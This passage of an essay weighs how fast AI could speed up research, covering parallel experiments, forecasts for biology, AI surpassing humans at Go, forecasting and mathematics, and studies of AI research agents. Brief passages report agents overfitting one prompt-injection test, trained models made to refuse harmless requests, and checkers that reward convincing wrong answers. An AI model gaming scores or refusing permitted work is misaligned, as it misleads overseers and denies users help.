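All of this assumes that the right explanation is among those being considered. William Farr would not have learned that cholera spread through polluted water by choosing carefully among theories about bad air.

### Running experiments at the same time

Researchers need at least ten experiments, but they may not have to run them one after another. If they can test any group of explanations together, they can run all ten at once and finish in a month.

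To do this, they number the explanations from 0 to 1,023 and write each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first experiment tests whether the right explanation is among those whose first digit is 1. The second does the same for the second digit, and so on. Together, the ten results give the number of the right explanation, and the experiments can all run at the same time.

A laboratory could use this method to find the one compound out of 1,024 that kills a certain bacterium. It would prepare ten dishes, each containing a different mixture of 512 compounds, and see in which dishes the bacteria died. This works only if exactly one compound is effective, the compounds don't interfere with each other, and each is still strong enough when mixed with 511 others. If the results are sometimes wrong, the laboratory needs more dishes, but it can test them all at the same time,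 so the experiment doesn't take longer.

A laboratory with 1,024 dishes could also test every compound separately and finish in the same month. Clever experimental design would then save materials but no time. It matters more when a laboratory can run only a few experiments at once, or when each one is very expensive.

Many experiments can't run at the same time because one depends on the result of another. A company has to find a safe dose of a drug before it can give that dose to thousands of patients. A breeder can't study a mouse's grandchildren before its children exist. Astronomers have to build a telescope before they can use its pictures to decide what to look at next.

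In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology and argues that the available tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Developing better tools is also research, so it takes time.

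Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for a result by running the follow-up experiments for every possible outcome in advance. Suppose a project consists of five yes-or-no experiments, each lasting a month, and each result determines which experiment comes next. Run in sequence, they take five months. If the researchers can foresee all the possible follow-ups, they can run them all in the first month and ignore the irrelevant ones, but this takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 experiments instead of five. With 20 steps, it would take more than a million. A large supply of AI researchers and laboratory robots could therefore speed up short chains of experiments, but could hardly speed up long ones unless somebody found a way to skip steps.

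### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei takes delays like these into account and still estimates that "powerful AI" could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He assumes that this AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies.

Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are new ways to observe or change living things, such as gene editing. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck, and many came from small projects that nobody thought promising. He also believes that most of them don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

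He adds that people could have made many of these discoveries sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. The example is not clear-cut, because much of that time went into finding out what CRISPR was. Researchers needed enough viral genomes to recognise viral DNA in it, and then experiments to show that it protected bacteria. A better mind might have seen the connection earlier, but probably not in the 1980s.

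The speed-up also depends on how the major discoveries combine with the rest of biology. Suppose they account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, biology moves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, which gives 55 years of progress in ten and just reaches the bottom of Amodei's range. But if each advance requires both kinds of work in turn, and each kind now takes half the time, the speed-up is only 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Amodei would reject the second calculation because he expects the rest of biology mostly to follow from the major discoveries, and his forecast depends on that expectation being right.

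Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Amodei says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a very large trial can detect the benefit. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. But a trial with fewer patients doesn't necessarily end sooner. To show that a drug prevents dementia, doctors have to wait until some of the people who didn't take it become ill. Amodei admits in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he considers without anyone yet knowing it.

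He is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since much work could happen in parallel. The two positions are consistent if most discoveries need only short chains of experiments.

Amodei's public statements have since become bolder. In September, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that his 2024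 timeline began only once powerful AI existed, and that he had different goals for each disease. For example, he thought it might be very hard to reverse existing damage from Alzheimer's. A deadline that starts now leaves less time for experiments if powerful AI is still some years away.

Drug company executives doubted Amodei's forecast. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, quotes Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, who thinks it is unlikely to come true and sees randomised trials in people as the main delay. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals said that his company had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Leiden's experience is weak evidence about what would happen after parity, because the systems he tried can't do all the work of research, but Ricks's objection applies to any AI. NDTV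 Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* says drugs usually take 10 to 12 years to develop, so one started today at that pace would miss Amodei's deadline.

### From discovery to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform society, even if it eventually becomes as important as electricity. Their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between new AI methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products, and argues that each progresses on its own timescale. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method, code editors built on them as products, and people who use AI to make simple apps as early adopters.

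Narayanan thinks the outside world also limits how fast AI itself can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who expects faster change, he argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations. Learning this way is harder when mistakes have serious consequences. AI is therefore likely to get practice at low-risk work, such as summarising the literature, much sooner than at work such as setting doses in a clinical trial, where a mistake can kill someone.

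He also names developments that would count against his view, such as AI that learned from games and then did well at open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations. When Cotra asked how he would react if AI companies quickly began to trust their systems with broad responsibilities, up to the level of a team leader, he said this would substantially change his mind about much of what they had discussed. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, which is a step in that direction. But people still supervise that work, and most of it takes place on computers, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

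*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The disagreement is mostly about how soon society would change, and research could be very fast even if adoption were slow. AI could discover a hundred useful materials in a year while builders kept using concrete. Slow adoption holds back research mainly when researchers need one discovery as a tool to make the next. For example, a laboratory can't use a new kind of microscope until someone has built it, installed it and learned to trust its images.

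## What happened after AI passed humans in games, prediction and mathematics

Games and pure mathematics don't require physical experiments, so they come close to showing what more thinking can achieve on its own. AI has surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, and since September 2026 it has produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations. If AI ability had a general ceiling near the human level, progress in these fields should have slowed soon after AI reached that level.

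### Chess and Go

In 1967 Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, played tournament chess about as well as an ordinary club player. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go programs also took about thirty years to get from beginner to champion. They played like beginners in the 1980s and like strong amateurs around 2010, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

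They kept improving after that. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014, the highest any person has achieved, while the best programs now have ratings of around 3,600. Chess uses the Elo scale, on which a player who is D points weaker than an opponent can expect to score this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a player rated 700 points below an opponent, the expected score per game is 1/(1 + 56.2), or about 1.7%. A draw is worth half a point, so even at his best Carlsen could expect only three or four draws in a hundred games, and no wins. The gap is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

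AlphaGo improved even faster, by DeepMind's own ratings.

| Version | Year | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | Beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

By these ratings, AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, would win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself, starting from random moves. The training made no reference to human skill, and in one run the program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. However, superhuman Go programs had weaknesses that an amateur could exploit, and in 2024 researchers were still finding new ones in programs trained to resist the earlier attacks.

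Progress can also stop because a game leaves no room for better play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no program, however intelligent, can beat a perfect player. The champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, so a human had already come close to perfect play. Chess may be similar, since the top programs draw so often that organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. If their ratings level off, the most likely reason is that they make almost no mistakes for opponents to exploit.

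Pei Wang would say that these programs gained skill, so they don't refute his claim that the principles of intelligence have a ceiling. But they show that a system with a good way to practise can become far more skilled than the best people.

### Forecasting

Prediction has a different limit, because chance affects most of the events that people want to forecast. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the average score is

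p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, which comes from chance. For an event with a 70% probability, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, all of it from this term, and one who says 80% averages 0.22. A much better forecaster may therefore have only a slightly better score.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 it reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. These scores are well below 0.21 because many of the questions had nearly certain answers. The institute expected AI to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may have closed, but these figures don't show AI surpassing people.

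Google DeepMind reported in December 2024 that its weather forecasting model, GenCast, was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures. Human forecasters have relied on such systems for decades, so GenCast was compared with the best tools people had built rather than with unaided people. Because weather is chaotic, even a perfect method probably couldn't predict it in detail much more than two weeks ahead.

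### Problem sets in mathematics

Mathematics is closer to research than games or forecasting, since solving an open problem is research. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors and reissued the tier with 43 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all but one, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score can't show that an AI has surpassed them.

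The problems of Paul Erdős are a better test, because many of them are still open. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand, which a public website tracks. In early 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported running its Aletheia system on 700 that the site listed as open. Experts graded 200 of the answers and found 137 wrong and 63 mathematically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 problems had already been solved in the literature, and the other five solutions appeared to be new. Models have become much stronger since then, so these counts are out of date, but they show that a correct argument can be worthless if it answers the wrong question, and that experts' time was a large part of the effort.

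### The Navier–Stokes problem

Mathematicians want to know whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

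OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents an unreleased model's proof that a blow-up can happen. In the model's construction, a vortex spirals inward and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model all six open Millennium problems without expecting it to solve any.

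As many as 10,000 copies of the model worked for about 88 hours and sent each other 2.7 million messages. That is at most 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person almost 500 years at 1,800 hours a year. OpenAI said the computing cost millions of dollars. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that a customer would have paid about $22 million. If the cost keeps falling by a factor of four a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, the same run will cost about $21 in ten years.

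A second model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. But Lean checks only the code, not whether it matches the original proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code doesn't match OpenAI's written paper. For example, the code proves a weaker version of one estimate in the paper, using a different argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code proves the main result. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

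The result is therefore probably correct but not yet official. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes the Clay institute as saying that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that its review will be "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted.

The proof also relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid. The official problem allows this, but many mathematicians care more about the case without one. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked with AI, posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up without any force. They had not released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

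### Hundreds of manuscripts, and a theory in physics

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on problems in mathematics and computer science. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. That is roughly nine groups for every hundred problems, although some contain only partial progress. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

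If that is accurate, these results differ from the Navier–Stokes proof because ten thousand agents might succeed through numbers alone, but a single agent that solves an open problem in the equivalent of a few hours must be unusually fast, unusually good, or both. However, OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating claims about single agents as unverified until others can use the model and repeat its results.

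Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Many have proofs in Lean, and OpenAI is adding more. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* says that OpenAI has already retracted some papers because of mistakes. At the end of 2026, it is safer to judge the results one by one than to count all 722 as discoveries.

OpenAI announced three larger results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, to any number of dimensions. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow the fastest algorithms for certain problems must be. OpenAI published the model's output for these two so that experts could study it.

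The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically consistent without approximations, and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. It kept the proof secret while five outside physicists assessed it, and they accepted it on 10 November. As Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains, the physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The second part remains open.

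### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the true count stays as close to this estimate as possible. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function equals zero.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis while working with Claude, and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also accepted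 it. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false argument.

This is stronger verification than most human proofs receive, but it didn't show why the hypothesis was true. The original code was full of unnecessary material, and Alpöge admitted that he didn't yet understand parts of the argument. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a news report, says that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines within five days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version and has begun to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on this work but leaves one arithmetic bound for others to prove. By the end of 2026 there was very little doubt that the proof was correct, but mathematicians were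 still working out a complete explanation.

### New ideas or faster use of old ones

Several of these results rely heavily on earlier human work. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, told Mint that with "ten Balabans" the work would have been finished by the 1990s. That suggests a collective advantage, in which many competent workers complete a known programme. Witten knows of no similar foundation for the second part of the problem, and guesses that a solution is far off.

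The Navier–Stokes proof also had predecessors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a programme for producing blow-ups with an irregular force, whereas OpenAI's proof uses a smooth one. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Alpöge's unpublished drafts, which they had kept in an OpenAI coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the drafts before the pair published their work. However, The Pioneer reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. This possibility makes it harder to tell how much the model found on its own.

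The Riemann proof is the best candidate for a new idea. Much of it uses known tools, and Alpöge regards it as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a similar problem in the 1960s. But the proof repeatedly applies an operation called a theta lift, which turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes chains of about √x lifts, where x is how far up the number line the argument goes. For primes up to a trillion, that means about a million lifts. Claude suggested making the chains this long, and Alpöge expected other mathematicians to find their length astonishing.

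Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says that Rubinstein's exposition reveals a surprising connection between prime numbers and elliptic curves, which mathematicians usually study for other reasons. The Lean and Mathlib communities also speak of "new ideas in this proof". But a person chose the problem and the general approach. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood, and that Claude then supplied key steps. A million repetitions of a known operation may count as a new idea or as a very bold combination of old ones, depending on how strictly one defines "new".

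Many mathematicians would give a person full credit for such a combination. When OpenAI's October release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", the field's most famous award, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The mathematician who wrote CNA's commentary is more sceptical. He thinks current AI could have sped up the invention of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI scanners produce an image from far fewer measurements, but wouldn't have known to ask the questions that led to it.

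His objection is about choosing questions, and people had posed all of the famous problems, so these results don't answer it or settle whether there is an abstraction barrier. They do show that AI can find proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find. At this step of research, that is well beyond the level of a competent researcher, even if every idea in the proofs turns out to come from earlier human work.

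### What a proof leaves out

Some philosophers and mathematicians deny that AI has solved these problems. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without grasping the ideas behind it. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution must be both.

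Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. A machine that only supplied answers would therefore be less useful than it sounds.

This is a serious objection to calling mathematics "solved", but a weaker one to the claim that AI is far ahead at finding proofs. Understanding may also just take longer. The Riemann proof shrank by more than 99% in five days, and AI helped with both the shortening and the first explanations. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote in response to the proof that "the work on RH can begin". If AI also became good at explaining its proofs, the gap that De Toffoli and Duede describe would narrow, though people would still need time to learn what it had found.

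### Cheap and reliable checking

Progress continued past the human level in games and mathematics partly because the results are easy to check. The rules of Go determine who won even if no person understands the moves. Lean can accept or reject a proof that nobody has read. Forecasts can also be checked, but only once the outcome is known. Protein structure predictions could be compared with the many structures that laboratories had already measured.

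In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) says mathematics suits AI because computers can verify proofs objectively, the work is entirely digital, and there is a large amount of high-quality data. He says AI performs much worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Even in mathematics, most problems at the frontier remain unsolved after enormous amounts of computing, so AI is still far from able to prove whatever people ask.

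Reliable checking makes it useful to attempt a problem many times, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one right answer. If a computer can recognise a right answer, the wrong ones waste only computing time.

Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. Among 3,000 attempts, it will accept about 30 wrong answers along with about three right ones. Only about one in eleven accepted answers will be correct, and making more attempts won't improve that share. A laboratory that can follow up only a few answers will mostly follow up mistakes. If developers use the checker to train the next model, they will also reward whatever makes wrong answers look convincing.

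Genewein and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the evaluation problem. To improve a system, developers must be able to tell better work from worse, which becomes harder once the work goes beyond what people can judge. This limits how much we can learn about other research from chess or mathematics. Researchers have no equivalent of Lean for checking a new theory of depression, and a treatment may look promising for years before a large trial shows that it doesn't work. An AI might be able to think of much better treatments than people can, but nobody could train or select it for that ability as easily as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to win at Go.

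Progress in such fields could still continue past the human level despite the evaluation problem. People have the same difficulty judging their own work, but science advances because experiments eventually expose many of the mistakes. A system that learned to reason well in mathematics might also carry some of that skill into medicine, but success in a field with a perfect checker is weak evidence about how much will carry over.

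Research on AI itself falls between these cases. A laboratory can measure within days whether a new algorithm trains a model faster. It has a much harder time telling whether a higher test score comes from better reasoning or from test questions accidentally included in the training data.

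## Whether numbers and speed make up for weaker judgement

In the summer of 2026, two research groups published tests of how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 does AI research. In one test its papers received clear rejections, and in the other its methods beat the ideas of experienced researchers. Both tests used the same model, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks.

### An open question and a measurable target

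Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper fit for a top conference, with $3,000 for running its model and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would any submission.

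The agents did all the engineering the research required, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computers. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents started from sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' first ideas, but gave them up after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and neither started over.

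More time or money might not have helped, because both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But the papers weren't borderline cases, since the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either.

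In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the same model a scored task. Its agents tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel and shared their code and results. Each attempt took about half an hour of training. A separate program scored each attempt by how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour it closed.

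For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each of their ideas. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the best automated method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. They did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

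The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of about 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. For one of the problems, deception, the best human idea and the best automated method shared a core mechanism, so the agents' advantage there may have come mostly from refining it.

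The score explains much of the difference between the two studies. Chen's agents didn't have to know in advance which ideas were good, because they could try one and soon see its score. In the first study, when an experiment failed, the agent had no score to help it work out whether its hypothesis was wrong or its test was too weak. It had to judge that for itself and usually blamed the hypothesis. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research of this kind, where people also struggle to check the work, mistakes can go unnoticed and leave everyone wrongly confident.

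Even when a target is measurable, someone has to judge what to measure. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents improve a model's score on only one test of whether it obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed 2% of the gap on a similar test that the agents hadn't worked on, and made the model worse on a second one. In the main study, people chose three to five tests, and the agents had to do well on all of them at once.

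### Ideas before and after testing

Earlier experiments had shown that it is hard to judge research ideas before anyone tries them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the AI, rated its ideas as more novel, at 5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale. The researchers may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot.

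The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), tested whether the ideas worked. The team assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
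|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure that both reviews used. The AI's ideas finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than current models, so these scores are out of date as a measure of AI. Experts scored the ideas both before and after testing, yet on most measures the two scores were only weakly related, and this finding about judgement may hold for longer.

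*rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) ran a similar test on current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and separate agents attempted them all. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. That is a respectable number of worthwhile experiments from a few days of work, but the test included no human proposals for comparison. AI judges may also share the blind spots of the models they assess.

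*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged AI research ideas by how well they matched the choices of human researchers. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete plans, and reached only about 18% of the human level at matching ideas. Under this standard, a better idea that nobody has pursued counts as a failure. The test therefore measures how well AI anticipates human research, which is only part of good judgement.

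### Tests of research judgement

One direct test of judgement is to predict which of two ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) ran this test on 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. Ordinary models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 other pairs, with a tool for finding relevant papers, was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing it scored 64.4%, well ahead of 25 human experts.

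So at least some research judgement can come from training on past results, as Pei Wang's distinction between mechanism and acquired skill suggests. But published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed completely, so the test measures the ability to spot those less well.

Kanke found less impressive judgement when models assessed their own proposals. Before any experiment ran, each agent ranked its five proposals and estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold it had set. Its first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that this choice was better than the proposal the agent had written first. The agents' probabilities were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had read only the original paper and the proposals.

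The best results for AI come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The study gave models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research and let them decide which experiments to run. The same AI programmer wrote the code for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Each participant had 40 hours on one powerful chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

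This comparison was stricter than Chen's because it set a model's average attempt against the best human attempt. It is evidence that models can choose experiments better than experts, at least when someone else has posed the problem. Speed may have contributed, since a model can do far more thinking than a person between experiments, and only the experiments counted towards the 40 hours.

Since December 2025, the computing advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because progress on a problem usually slows over time. If each doubling of computing adds 5 points and the expert finishes with 100, a model that finishes with 106 after 40 hours will have reached 100 after about 17 hours. That makes it 2.3 times as efficient, even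 though its final score is only 6% higher.

TasteVal and Kanke's study also test different parts of judgement. In TasteVal, a model sees the results of one experiment before it chooses the next, so it can recover from a bad choice. Kanke's agents had to rank their proposals without seeing any results. Models may therefore be better at learning from experiments than at judging beforehand which are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check.

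### What more attempts add

Running more agents for longer gives them more chances to find something good, but the gains tend to shrink. In their largest experiments, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for a week on all ten behaviours at once. They did this for two larger language models and gave each agent eight powerful chips. The score reflects how many behaviours improved and by how much.

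| Time | Best score with GLM-4-32B | Best score with Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

With the first model, the agents achieved just over half their final score in the first two hours. With the second, they made 112 further attempts over the last 80 hours without improvement. The agents did find some methods that scored much higher, but Chen and colleagues rejected them, mostly because these methods made the model refuse harmless requests. A better idea might have avoided that trade-off, but the agents didn't find one in a week of searching.

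Past some point, methods with higher scores also stopped producing better behaviour. For deception, Chen and colleagues tested a few of the methods in simulated conversations, where a lower rating is safer. The untrained model was rated 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking was rated 5.4, about the same as the winner's 5.7. They tested only four methods for each of two problems, so the levelling off is uncertain.

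Returns shrink partly because copies of a model tend to have similar ideas. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had their agent generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. The agent could see the titles of its earlier ideas and had instructions not to repeat them. Current models still converge to some extent. For one paper in Kanke's study, four leading models, each working alone and in a team, all began with the same proposal.

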